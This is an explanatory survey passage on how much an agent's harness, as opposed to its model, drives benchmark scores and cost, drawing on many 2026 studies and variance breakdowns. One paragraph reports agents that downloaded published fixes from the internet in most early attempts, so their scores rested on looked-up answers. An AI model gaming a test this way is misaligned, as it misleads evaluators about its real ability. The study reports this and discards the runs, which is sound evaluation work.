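The notes file should record which findings are certain. In CompAct-Bench, summaries sometimes presented a guess as fact. This error appeared in 57% of the cases where the agent stopped early with a wrong or incomplete result, and in 46% of those where it ran out of actions. The refund agent's notes, for example, must not change "the customer may have used a gift card" to "the customer used a gift card".

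A full log is useful for investigating complaints, but the agent may not make good use of it, because it has no reason to search for an instruction it doesn't know it has forgotten. When Salle and colleagues saved the entire history to a file, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well as before, but GPT-5.3-Codex's score for reproducing papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

The shop can test its arrangement by giving the agent an instruction, triggering compaction, and then making a request likely to lead the agent to break the instruction. It shouldn't save money by lowering the compaction threshold for these tests, because shorter conversations would make the product look safer than it is. Wang and colleagues found that up to about 90% of constraints survived in tool-use sessions of 10,000 tokens, and far fewer in sessions of 100,000.

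## How much does the harness matter compared with the model?

A company usually adopts a harness as a package, with its compaction method, tools and stopping rule already chosen, and then picks a model to run in it. Researchers have measured how much the harness and the model each affect test scores. Some found that the harness matters at least as much as the model, while others found that it matters far less.

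### Splitting the variation in scores

Suppose the shop tests its refund agent with two models in two harnesses.

| | Harness X | Harness Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 64 | 62 |
| Model B | 70 | 66 | 68 |
| Average | 65 | 65 | 65 |

The effect of the harness depends on the model, which statisticians call an interaction. Moving from harness X to harness Y raises model A's score by four points and lowers model B's by four. Both harnesses average 65 because these changes cancel out.

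Wang and colleagues, in their study of medical tasks, write the score of model m in harness h on run r as a sum:

- yₘₕᵣ = μ + αₘ + βₕ + γₘₕ + εₘₕᵣ

Here μ is the overall average, αₘ is the model's average minus μ, and βₕ is the harness's average minus μ. The interaction γₘₕ is the part of the model and harness pair's average that μ, αₘ and βₕ don't account for, and εₘₕᵣ is a single run's result minus the pair's average. If every model runs in every harness equally often, the squares of αₘ, βₕ, γₘₕ and εₘₕᵣ, summed over all runs, add up exactly to the total variation, so each accounts for a share of it.

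In the shop's table, μ is 65, the model effects are −3 and +3, the harness effects are 0, and the interactions are −2 or +2. Over the four scores, the model contributes 4 × 3² = 36, the harness 0 and the interaction 4 × 2² = 16. The model's share is 36/52, or 69%, and the interaction's is 31%.

With one run per model-harness pair, the results alone can't show whether the interaction is real or due to chance. The evidence for an interaction here is that one model gained four points and the other lost four, a contrast of eight points. Given the rerun variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured on 500 tasks, this contrast would have a standard error of about 3 points, so it would be hard to dismiss. On 50 tasks, the standard error would be about 9.5 points, and the interaction could be due entirely to chance.

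The shares also depend on which models are in the test. If the shop adds a weak model that scores 30 in both harnesses, the model's share rises from 69% to 99% and the interaction's share falls to 1%, even though models A and B respond to the harnesses as before.

Zhang and colleagues use a different summary. They calculate the variance across harnesses for each model and average these variances to get HV. They then calculate the variance across models for each harness and average those to get MV. In the shop's table, HV is 4 and MV is 13. The interaction counts towards both, so HV exceeds MV only when the harness's own share is larger than the model's.

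### Studies that found large effects

*How good is your harness?*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, uses a statistical method to separate the effects of the harness and the model on agents' scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the set of command-line tasks. It reports that picking the best harness raised scores about as much as picking the best model, and that some harnesses suited some models better than others.

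*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models in each of six harnesses on 106 tasks, such as summarizing sales data under a company policy or repairing a program. Averaged over the models, the harness NanoBot scored 76.2 and OpenClaw 52.4, a gap of 23.8 points. Each model attempted each task only once per harness, but each harness's average covers 848 attempts, so variation between reruns adds a standard error of at most 1.7 points to it, too little to explain the gap.

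The score multiplies how much of the task the agent completed by the average of three ratings of how well it worked, so an agent that finishes the task clumsily still loses points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned the ratings after reading the trace. On completion alone, NanoBot scored 81.6% and OpenClaw 60.0%, so most of the gap remains. The most common fault in failed runs, found in 36.4% of them, was output that had the wrong format or missing parts.

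*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three harnesses on 139 GAIA questions, with three attempts planned for each. Starace published the hypotheses before collecting any data. One harness was a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls, another had the model act in turn as planner, worker and reviewer, and the third had it write a plan and then carry it out. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 56% of the time in the simple loop and 84% of the time in the harness with a reviewer role.

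That figure leaves out attempts that ended in a software error between the test system and Anthropic's servers. Counting those attempts as wrong halves the gap to 14 points. The error mostly affected the two planning harnesses, so 14 is probably too low, but 28 may be too high if the excluded attempts involved harder questions. The simple loop also had different tools, including a web browser instead of a search tool. A buyer comparing complete products would want to include that difference, but because of it, the gap doesn't measure the effect of planning alone. Other models' scores varied less across harnesses. GPT-5.5's best and worst harnesses were 4 points apart on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones.

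Gundlach, Brown and colleagues examined both price and accuracy for 18 models, using results from Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The leaderboard often tests a model both in a general-purpose harness and in one built for the benchmark. In the strongest cases, the specialized harness reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that AI progress cuts the price of a given level of performance about tenfold per year, so switching to the specialized harness in those cases would reduce the price by as much as roughly two years of progress.

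They also tested whether the model or the harness better explains accuracy. They converted each accuracy p to ln(p/(1 − p)), a scale on which a rise from 94% to 95% counts almost five times as much as a rise from 50% to 51%. An equation with only price and benchmark explained about 52% of the variation, and adding the harness improved the fit more than adding the model did.

This comparison probably understates the model's importance. Better models tend to cost more, so the equation's price term already accounts for some of the differences between models. Most of the harnesses also appear on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to tell a good harness from an easy set of tasks. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on their baseline. The specialized harnesses would have looked less impressive against a better general-purpose one.

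Zhang and colleagues report the highest ratio of HV to MV, 7.8. They ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. Moving from the most basic harness to the most elaborate raised the three models' scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while the scores of models in the same harness differed by at most 5 points.

The researchers chose models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard and deliberately built different harnesses. The basic harness couldn't compress its context, retry failed tool calls or check its output. The researchers argue that this is the right comparison because buyers usually choose between models of similar strength. But few buyers would choose a harness that can't retry a failed call. The gaps between the models are also no larger than chance could produce between two runs on 100 tasks, so the six reversals in the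 models' order that Zhang and colleagues counted are weak evidence that model and harness interact.

### Studies that found small effects

Shi and colleagues ran eight models three times on 54 benchmarks, each model in two harnesses, Terminus-2 and the one from the model's maker. After they adjusted for benchmark difficulty, the best and worst models were 45.1 points apart and the best and worst harnesses were 8.7 points apart, a ratio of 5.2. The ratio is high partly because their models varied widely in strength. A difference of 8.7 points may matter more between models of similar strength. The six leading models on SWE-bench Pro were only 4.9 points apart when they shared a harness.

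Wang and colleagues tested five open models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, running every combination three times, for 8,025 attempts in all. This design let them separate four sources of variation. The model accounted for 58%, the harness for 12%, the interaction between the two for 12%, and differences between repeated runs for 18%.

These shares are averages over four kinds of work with very different results. When agents had to find a fact in a patient's long history, the harness accounted for 25% of the variation, or 40% including the interaction. In planning tasks, such as finding every clinical trial a patient qualifies for, agents rarely succeeded, and differences between reruns explained more of the variation (40%) than the model did (36%).

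Wang and colleagues also found that the harnesses differed mainly in whether the agent delivered an answer. They examined ten pairings of a model with either the calculation tasks or the patient histories. In eight of them, scores on the questions that the agent answered in every harness differed by only 0.02 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the share of questions answered differed by as much as 54 percentage points. With one Qwen model, the harness ZeroClaw ran out of time in 50 of 96 attempts at the calculations, and failures like this can give a capable model a low score.

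In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev compared two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Changing the harness changed a model's success rate by 0 to 8 percentage points, and only the largest difference was statistically significant. But a test with 50 tasks can easily miss a difference that would matter to a buyer.

Liu and Han designed their study around that problem. They ran seven models in three widely used coding harnesses and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the hardest tasks, changing the harness altered about as many outcomes as rerunning the same setup did, while changing the model altered twice as many.

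Their other measurements agree. In 12 cases, two harnesses got different results on the same task in each of two runs, and the same harness won both times in only five. Two runs of the same model edited similar sets of files, whether they used the same harness (an overlap of 0.80, where 1 means identical) or different ones (0.79). The overlap fell to 0.74 when the model changed.

On 445 somewhat easier tasks, Liu and Han ruled out a difference in success rate of more than 5 points in eight of 12 comparisons between harnesses. Claude Code sends the model far more instructions than Mini-SWE-Agent does, yet the two harnesses' success rates, averaged over four models, differed by only 0.2 points.

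The two clear exceptions both involved the harness OpenCode. With Qwen3.8-27B on the 445 tasks, it scored 8 to 9 points below the others. The model sometimes wrote replies longer than the harness allowed. Claude Code prompted it to continue, but OpenCode ended the run, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended this way failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode solved 27 of the 45 hardest tasks in each of two runs, while Mini-SWE-Agent solved 21 and 20. OpenCode worked best with DeepSeek on those tasks, but a team that tested only the Qwen model would have rejected it.

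### The models and harnesses in the comparison

Much of the disagreement comes from which models and harnesses the researchers chose. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models in the same four harnesses, so its data allow a direct check. The table shows how many of 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4 each model-harness pair solved.

| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen |
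|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 22 | 19 | 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 33 | 38 | 34 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 27 | 20 | 26 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 11 | 7 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Claude beats GPT by 8 percentage points in OpenHands and loses to it by 30 in PI. PI sets no time limit on commands, so a command that never finishes can leave the agent waiting until the task runs out of time. GPT did well in PI partly because it set its own time limits on most commands.

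Wang and colleagues' formula gives very different shares for these scores depending on whether we include all five models or only the strongest two. The table also includes the shares implied by Zhang and colleagues' scores. Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Comparison | Model | Harness | Interaction | Reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, five models | 58% | 12% | 12% | 18% |
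| Li and colleagues, five models | 88% | 2% | 10% | Not separated |
| Li and colleagues, Claude and GPT only | 42% | 13% | 46% | Not separated |
| Zhang and colleagues, three similar models | 3% | 88% | 9% | Not separated |

Removing the three weaker models halves the share of variation due to the model, although the other models' scores stay the same. Most of the remaining variation comes from the interaction between model and harness, and probably little of that is due to chance. If rerunning the tests changes 13% of outcomes, as in Liu and Han's study, chance would account for less than a tenth of the interaction for Claude and GPT.

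The same thing happened in Wang and colleagues' data, where dropping two of the five models reversed the conclusion about whether the harness or the model mattered more. On questions about long patient histories, HV was 0.64 times MV with all five models and 1.45 times MV with the three that the researchers treated as their main models.

A company that wants to replace an expensive model with a small, cheap one should look at results for a wide range of models, which suggest that the model will usually matter more than the harness. A company choosing between two leading models is in the same position as the buyer in Zhang and colleagues' paper. Zhang and colleagues say their thesis would fail if a test of comparable models on long tasks found more variation between models than between harnesses. Li and colleagues' scores for Claude and GPT varied more between models than between harnesses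 on Terminal-Bench 4, but less on the study's two other benchmarks. On one of those two, however, the models differed by only about 2 points, which could easily be due to chance.

The range of harnesses a study compares matters just as much, because harness effects are likely to be larger when some of the harnesses suit the work badly. Liu and Han chose three mature products that many programmers use. Harness-Bench includes general assistants run with their default settings, and Starace's simple loop is the default in a testing library.

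Testing more models also widens the gap between the best and the worst. Liu and Han cite a benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, on which scores ranged over 4.9 points across five harnesses with one model, and over 16.8 points across twelve models in one harness. If models and harnesses varied equally, the range across twelve models would typically be about 1.4 times the range across five harnesses. The observed ratio is 3.4, so the model still appears to matter more on this benchmark, but part of the difference is expected from testing more models than harnesses.

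### Connections, internet access and leaderboards

Liu and Han criticize earlier comparisons for relying on single runs. The criticism is fair for gaps of a few points on a few dozen tasks, such as most of those Vats and Golev found. But variation between runs can't explain the 23.8-point gap in Harness-Bench, or Claude's 17-task difference between OpenHands and PI.

A bad connection between a harness and a benchmark can produce gaps of that size. Every benchmark needs an adapter, software that passes the task to the harness and collects the result. Liu and Han cite Claw-SWE-Bench, a study of five harnesses in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one, using the same model. Scores across the five harnesses differed by at most 27.4 points, about half the effect of improving that one adapter.

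Adapters may also have affected Harness-Bench, but Yao and colleagues don't report testing this. OpenClaw came last there, nine points behind ZeroClaw. In Wang and colleagues' study, ZeroClaw ranked lowest on average and OpenClaw ranked one place above it. The two studies used different tasks and models, so OpenClaw may instead have suited one set of tasks better. Either way, OpenClaw's 52.4 on Harness-Bench is a poor guide to how it would do elsewhere.

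Internet access can distort a comparison too. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents could reach the web, and the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts. Of the graded attempts that downloaded the fix, 96% passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. Claude models downloaded it in 4 of 445 attempts. Liu and Han discarded all of these results and blocked internet access. Keeping the results could have made a harness look better at programming because it had a good web search tool, or a model look better because it looked up answers.

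Many leaderboards lack the crossed design of the shop's table, in which every model runs in every harness, because companies submit only the pairs they choose. If the shop could see only model A in harness X (60) and model B in harness Y (66), it couldn't tell whether the six points came from the model or the harness. Statistical methods can separate the two only if enough models share harnesses. Gundlach and colleagues, for example, saw exceptional results for Claude Code with Claude models, and suggest that Anthropic may develop the two together. They can't test this because they have no results for other companies' models in Claude Code.

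Li and colleagues' results partly support the idea that a model scores highest in its maker's own harness. Claude Code was the best of the five harnesses they tried with Claude on two benchmarks, by 3.5 and 1.1 points, but OpenHands beat it by 7.9 points on Terminal-Bench 4. Codex, OpenAI's harness, was never the best one for GPT-6 Astra.

### Accuracy and cost

A harness can change the cost of a task even when it barely changes the success rate. Vats and Golev found that token use per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40, even though success rates were close. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra solved 60% of tasks in PI at $4.66 per task and 52% in DeepSeek Harness at $19.94 per task, or about $8 and $38 per solved task. Claude Opus 5 cost about $67 per solved task in PI, because its attempts there were expensive and usually failed.

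Liu and Han trace these differences to the length of the instructions and tool descriptions, how much history the harness keeps, and how many steps the model takes. An agent resends its whole input at every step, so long instructions add tokens each time. The instructions take about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in Mini-SWE-Agent.

The harness with the shortest instructions doesn't always cost the least, because it may need more steps. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Mini-SWE-Agent had the least text per step but used the most tokens overall, since it needed 141 steps per task, compared with 104 for Claude Code. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost 4.28 yuan per solved task and OpenCode cost 1.36. Claude Code solved 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode solved 36. The five extra successes cost about 25 yuan each, and a difference that small could be chance. The choice of harness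 affected cost less with Claude Opus 5.5, where the most expensive harness cost only 8% more per attempt than the cheapest.

The largest ratios, such as Vats and Golev's 40 and Gundlach and colleagues' 100, describe extreme cases. They still show how the harness can matter a great deal to a company's budget while barely affecting its success rate. Harness updates can also raise costs. Liu and Han cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one harness, over which token use nearly doubled without a significant improvement in score.

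### The case for disclosing the harness

Zhang and colleagues propose that anyone who publishes an agent's score should publish a "Harness Card" with it. The card would describe where the agent runs and under what limits, its tools, how the harness manages context, when it retries or stops, what it records, how it checks the output, and which actions need permission. A reader could then see whether two scores came from comparable systems.

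Benchmarks could require everyone to use the same harness. Zhang and colleagues accept this as a valid way to compare models, but the choice of harness can decide which model wins. On Terminal-Bench 4, Claude would lead GPT if the organizers chose OpenHands and trail far behind if they chose PI. A fixed harness therefore allows a fair comparison of models only within that harness.

Disclosing the harness matters less to a customer who buys a complete agent, because that customer needs the combined score of the model and harness. Disclosure is necessary when readers use the score to rank models, or when a company plans to put the model into its own harness.

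A card can't show how much of a score is due to the harness. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues recommend testing at least two models in at least two harnesses on the same tasks. Liu and Han would also rerun an unchanged pair of model and harness, so that readers can compare any difference with ordinary variation. The card would also need exact version numbers, since popular coding harnesses are updated more than twice a day.

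The shop can run the same small test on its own requests. If both models do better in the same harness, it can choose that harness first and then compare models in it. If each model does better in a different harness, as in the example with models A and B, it has to choose the model and harness together.

### The Remote Labor Index

None of these experiments covers how agents progress over a long period, when models and harnesses improve together. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete freelance projects that clients had paid for at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

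That is a rise of 38.8 points in 13 months, larger than most of the gaps between harnesses in the studies above. But a harness can occasionally make that much difference. On Wang and colleagues' questions about patient histories, the open model GPT-OSS-120B scored 36% in ZeroClaw and 80% in Claude Code. So we can't tell from the size of the rise how much of it came from better models. A score near zero can also be due more to the harness than to the model. On the browser tasks, GPT-OSS-120B succeeded between 0% and 3% of the time in four harnesses and 26% in Claude Code. Some of the failures in October 2025 may likewise have come from agents that couldn't open a client's files or deliver the finished work.

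Anthropic also reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 21%, roughly half of Fable 5.2's score. If both models ran in the same harness, that gap is evidence of how much a stronger model adds. Measuring how much the harness contributed to the rise since 2025 would require running the best model of October 2025 in the harness of November 2026. Neither set of results includes such a run.

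## Which parts of a harness help, and do stronger models still need them?

Swapping one harness for another changes the instructions, the tools, the handling of old messages and the stopping rule all at once. If the shop's refund agent does better in a new harness, the score alone doesn't show which change helped. Researchers can find out by switching off one component of a harness and rerunning the same model on the same tasks.

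A test can also measure a component's effect only if the component is used during the test. In Wang and colleagues' study of medical tasks, summarization happened in only 2–5% of runs. Even if every summary had turned a complete failure into a complete success, a harness's average score would have risen by at most 5 points, so summarization can't explain larger gaps. To measure the effect of summaries, the researchers had to limit each input to 65,536 tokens, which made summaries more common.

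Removing components one at a time can also hide their value. For example, a harness might remind the agent of its plan and also check for a finished answer before the agent stops. If either component is enough to keep the agent from quitting early, removing just one would change nothing, and both would look useless.

### Removing parts from a coding harness

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a small harness in which they could vary the handling of the history, the use of a plan and the choice of tools. They tested three sizes of the open model Nemotron-3 (30, 120 and 550 billion parameters) and Mistral-Medium-3.5. Each agent tried the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 once per setting. The harness handled the history in one of five ways:

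- Do nothing, so the run ends with an error when the history outgrows the window.
- Replace old tool results with short placeholders.
- Use placeholders but save the originals, so the model can ask for them again.
- Summarize old messages.
- Combine these methods, adding placeholders at 60% of the usable window and summaries at 85%.

This made 20 settings for each model and benchmark, with windows of 32,000, 64,000, 96,000 and 128,000 tokens. Two more settings for each, one without the plan and one without the specialized tools, brought the total to 176 across all models and benchmarks. The table shows success rates on SWE-bench Verified, with the average cost per task in brackets.

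| Model | 32,000 tokens, nothing | 32,000, combined | 128,000, nothing | 128,000, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 30B | 9.4% ($0.04) | 21.2% ($0.11) | 24.8% ($0.09) | 25.2% ($0.09) |
| Nemotron 120B | 11.4% ($0.05) | 42.2% ($0.17) | 40.2% ($0.25) | 44.0% ($0.34) |
| Nemotron 550B | 6.4% ($0.26) | 55.6% ($1.45) | 59.8% ($2.08) | 65.8% ($2.33) |
| Mistral | 12.6% ($0.87) | 63.8% ($2.04) | 67.4% ($3.27) | 68.6% ($3.14) |

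Shortening the history helped mainly by preventing overflow. When the harness didn't shorten it, 78.7% of SWE-bench runs overflowed a 32,000-token window and 8.7% overflowed a 128,000-token window. No run overflowed with any of the four shortening methods. Averaged over models, those methods raised the success rate by 35.7 points at 32,000 tokens, 15.9 at 64,000, 5.5 at 96,000 and 2.7 at 128,000. On Terminal-Bench, the gain shrank from 9.5 to 2.8 points as the window grew. In the traces, agents did much the same work in the same order with or without shortening, but got further with it before the run ended.

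Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, found a similar benefit in an even smaller window of 20,480 tokens. Shortening old tool results and responding to stalled work raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. Lewis made both changes together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

In Fan and colleagues' tests, the four ways of shortening the history had similar success rates, but the combined method cost least on average. At 32,000 tokens, it cost about $0.84 per task across all models and both benchmarks, compared with $0.87 for summaries alone and $1.23 for placeholders alone. Saving the original tool results brought no clear gain because the models rarely retrieved them, and never did in more than half of the settings that offered the option. The success rates don't measure whether agents still followed instructions that a summary had left out.

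The next table covers planning and tools, tested with the combined method and the largest window. With planning on, the harness asks the model to write a list of steps, lets it update the list, and adds the current version to every input. In the last column, the model has only the command line instead of separate tools for reading, editing and searching files.

| Model | Benchmark | Plan and all tools | No plan | Command line only |
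|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 30B | SWE-bench | 25.2% ($0.09) | 13.6% ($0.02) | 10.2% ($0.03) |
| Nemotron 120B | SWE-bench | 44.0% ($0.34) | 46.6% ($0.25) | 42.4% ($0.35) |
| Nemotron 550B | SWE-bench | 65.8% ($2.33) | 67.8% ($3.31) | 69.4% ($1.11) |
| Mistral | SWE-bench | 68.6% ($3.14) | 69.0% ($4.65) | 45.4% ($1.72) |
| Nemotron 30B | Terminal-Bench | 13.5% ($0.14) | 9.0% ($0.08) | 3.4% ($0.02) |
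| Nemotron 120B | Terminal-Bench | 28.1% ($0.28) | 28.1% ($0.38) | 23.6% ($0.41) |
| Nemotron 550B | Terminal-Bench | 44.9% ($2.43) | 46.1% ($2.52) | 50.6% ($1.70) |
| Mistral | Terminal-Bench | 37.1% ($2.22) | 39.3% ($3.71) | 43.8% ($2.75) |

Planning reduced the share of the weakest model's SWE-bench runs that ended before it had edited a file from 68.6% to 27.8%. For Nemotron 550B and Mistral, planning cut the cost on SWE-bench by about 30%, mostly because they spent less time rechecking finished edits. Their success rates were slightly lower with a plan on both benchmarks, but the differences could be due to chance.

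Nemotron 30B did badly with only the command line because it kept calling tools that had been removed, which ended 66% of its Terminal-Bench runs. Nemotron 550B combined several operations in one command, so it needed fewer calls and cost 53% less on SWE-bench. When Mistral had all its tools, it used the command line for 72% of its actions on Terminal-Bench, and removing the other tools did no clear harm there. It used the command line for only 40% of its actions on SWE-bench, where a third of its runs ended with no edit at all once the other tools were removed.

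Removing the file tools also removed an automatic check for errors after each edit, so the tool comparison changed more than the number of tools. Fan and colleagues tested planning and tools only with the largest window, so a plan might matter more or less when the history is short.

### The same test on medical tasks

Wang and colleagues built MH-Lab, a harness with similar switches, and used it to test Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and GPT-OSS-120B on their 107 medical tasks, three times each. Scores run from 0 to 1.

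On the browser tasks, where agents move between a hospital's records and an insurer's website, Qwen scored 0.44 with everything switched on. Without summaries, its score fell by 0.39 and 67 of its 72 runs overflowed, while GPT-OSS's score fell from 0.18 to almost zero. On the short clinical calculations, turning off summaries changed each model's score by at most 0.01.

Planning again helped GPT-OSS keep working longer on the browser tasks. Without it, the model's median run fell from 176.5 turns to 63, and its score dropped by 0.18. Removing planning didn't change Qwen's browser score, but on the calculations Qwen failed to produce the required output in 47 of 96 runs, up from 24.

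The third switch hid the tool descriptions until the model searched for them. This tripled Qwen's token use on the calculations and left its score unchanged. In 95 of 96 runs, the model found the tool and called it by name, but the harness rejected the calls because it accepted only those made through a separate general-purpose command. On questions about patients' histories, the same setup lowered Qwen's score by 0.14. Wang and colleagues recommend letting the model call a tool directly once it has found it, as Claude Code does.

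The refund agent could have the same problem. If the shop hides 30 rarely used tools behind a search, it should measure the tokens saved and also check the traces for rejected calls.

### Why some runs end without an answer

An agent's success rate is the share of runs that deliver an answer multiplied by the share of those answers that are right. Suppose a model gets 80% of its delivered answers right. It succeeds 76% of the time in a harness where 95% of runs end with an answer, but only 40% of the time in one where half do.

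The harness affects whether an agent delivers an answer. It sets the time limit, controls whether a cut-off reply is continued, and rejects tool calls in the wrong format. It may also accept a plain message as the end of the run when the task called for a file. Each of these can cause a nearly finished job to score zero, which helps explain why Wang and colleagues' harnesses usually differed more in how often agents answered than in how good the answers were. The harness ZeroClaw can check that the agent has submitted an answer, and this check raised Qwen's score on patient histories from 0.42 to 0.51.

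A better harness can help an agent produce many more answers but only some of them may be correct. *CoTrace* (2026) describes a coding model whose developers improved its harness alongside its training. On the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, moving one version of the model from Mini-SWE-Agent to its matching harness cut the runs that ended without a patch from 155 to 64. The success rate rose from 24.7% to 35.0%, so the agent produced 91 more patches but solved only about 31 more tasks.

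### Adding parts to a minimal harness

In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked in the opposite direction, starting with Mini-SWE-Agent and adding one component at a time. They tested each version on the 200 program-rebuilding tasks of ProgramBench. The table gives the change in score in percentage points.

| Addition | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files | +4.6 | +3.5 |
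| Sub-agents designed for this kind of task | +5.9 | +4.5 |
| Context compression | −4.9 | −3.9 |
| All components together | +7.4 | +6.2 |

A plan and a library of written procedures helped a little, but sub-agents with general roles such as "architecture design" lowered the scores. With everything added, Qwen3.7-Max scored 50.3, close to its 52.3 in Claude Code. The sub-agents that helped had jobs that suit ProgramBench exactly, such as comparing the new program's behavior with the original's, so the gain may not carry over to other work.

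Overflow was probably rare here, which may explain why the harm from compression seems to contradict Fan and colleagues. Hu and colleagues allowed 350,000 tokens, and their token counts imply that the average input without compression was about 38,000 for Qwen and 71,000 for DeepSeek. Compression therefore removed information from many runs that would have fit without it. It also moved large tool results into files and showed the model only a short preview. With compression, Qwen took 41% fewer steps, so it may have stopped before the program was complete.

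### Will stronger models make harness work obsolete?

Anthropic's engineers expect better models to need less prescriptive engineering. Others expect the harness to matter more as companies train models and harnesses together. The engineers' forecast fits components that make up for a model's weaknesses, such as a plan that keeps it from stopping before the task is done. It fits less well for components that supply what no model can provide for itself, such as access to a shop's order records.

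Hu and colleagues' analysis of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard supports the first forecast. The harness OpenHands beat Mini-SWE-Agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.5 with the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. The better model left less room for improvement, but that explains only part of the change, because Mini-SWE-Agent's failures fell by about a quarter between the two models while OpenHands's lead fell by 60%. With a much newer model, the gap between harnesses may be close to zero. In Liu and Han's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 of the 45 hard tasks in every run with each of the three harnesses.

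On less familiar work, stronger models sometimes gained more from an elaborate harness. Hu and colleagues ran ten models in Mini-SWE-Agent and the more elaborate OpenCode. On 70 ProgramBench tasks, only the newest models consistently did better in OpenCode, and the pattern was similar on 54 varied tasks based on existing software projects. These samples are small, but the results suggest that weak models can't always use the extra tools well. In Fan and colleagues' tests, the strongest Nemotron model also gained more from history shortening at 128,000 tokens than the weakest, because its runs were longer.

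### 35 releases of one harness

Developers keep adding to harnesses, but the additions don't necessarily improve results. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent, all with the same Qwen model. Each release attempted 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice.

The success rate averaged 30.5% and ranged from 23% to 39%, with no significant trend across releases. One of the earliest releases had the highest score. Average token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest ones, a 71% increase that the paper describes as "nearly double". The instructions and tool descriptions had grown by about 8%, and agents took 18% more turns, each of which sent the longer history again.

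In one case, a release used 52% more tokens than the one from the day before, with the same success rate of 26%. The newer release rewrote the search tools and changed how tool results reached the model. Every change had passed the project's automatic checks, which tested whether the code worked but not how it affected the agent.

With only 50 tasks, the study could have missed a gradual improvement of a few points. Some updates also added features that SWE-bench doesn't measure, such as support for other languages. Each task had a ten-minute limit, so later releases may have failed some tasks only because they took more turns. The study used the same model throughout, so it can't show whether stronger models need less harness work. It still shows that a team should measure both success and cost before accepting an update.

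### Models trained in one harness

Some models do much worse outside the harness they were trained in, which is evidence for the second forecast. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) compared four open coding models with the general models they were trained from. The table shows success rates on SWE-bench Verified for two of the coding models, both trained on runs in OpenHands, and for their base models.

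| Model | OpenHands | Mini-SWE-Agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, base | 25.2% | 14.0% | 27.6% | 26.8% |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | 49.7% | 20.4% | 35.8% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, base | 29.0% | 8.0% | 18.4% | 23.2% |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 52.6% | 37.6% | 8.4% | 44.2% |

The Nebius model scored 29 points lower in Mini-SWE-Agent than in OpenHands. SWE-Lego nearly failed in OpenCode because it wrote tool calls in a format that OpenCode couldn't read. Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that the training caused these differences between harnesses, since the base models' scores varied by fewer points.

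The contrast is weaker in relative terms. Qwen3-32B's success rate was 72% lower with Mini-SWE-Agent than with OpenHands, a larger relative drop than SWE-Lego's. Much of what the trained models learned also carried over, since they beat their base models in 15 of the 16 comparisons across the four harnesses.

*Orchard* (2026) reports a similar loss. Models solved 53.5–57.9% of tasks in the harness used for their training and 19.0–28.0% in a different one. *Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026) tested Devstral-Small, a model developed with the makers of OpenHands. It solved 54 of 100 tasks in OpenHands and 22 in Mini-SWE-Agent. Another small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, did slightly better in Mini-SWE-Agent than in OpenHands.

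The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) explains that a model can come to depend on its harness by learning one format for tool calls, one arrangement of the history, or one set of prompts for when to reflect and when to stop. The developers address this by training the model in several harnesses, but this approach doesn't always work. One model in Thangarajah and colleagues' study had learned from varied formats and scored about 50% in both OpenHands and Claude Code, but only 26.2% in OpenCode and 15.6% in Mini-SWE-Agent.

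These are mostly small open models, and leading models seem less tied to a single harness. For example, GPT-6 Astra never did best in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, when Li and colleagues compared them. Training can also make parts of a harness unnecessary. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) describes training a model on its own successful runs in an improved harness, then removing the improvements. Whether the model kept the benefit depended on its size.

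### Letting models improve the harness

If models can write good harnesses, companies may do less of this work by hand even if harnesses remain important. In the usual method, a model repeatedly reads traces of failed runs, edits the harness, tests the new version, and keeps the edits that help. This can produce a harness that works well only on the tasks used to develop it, so researchers have to test the final version on other tasks.

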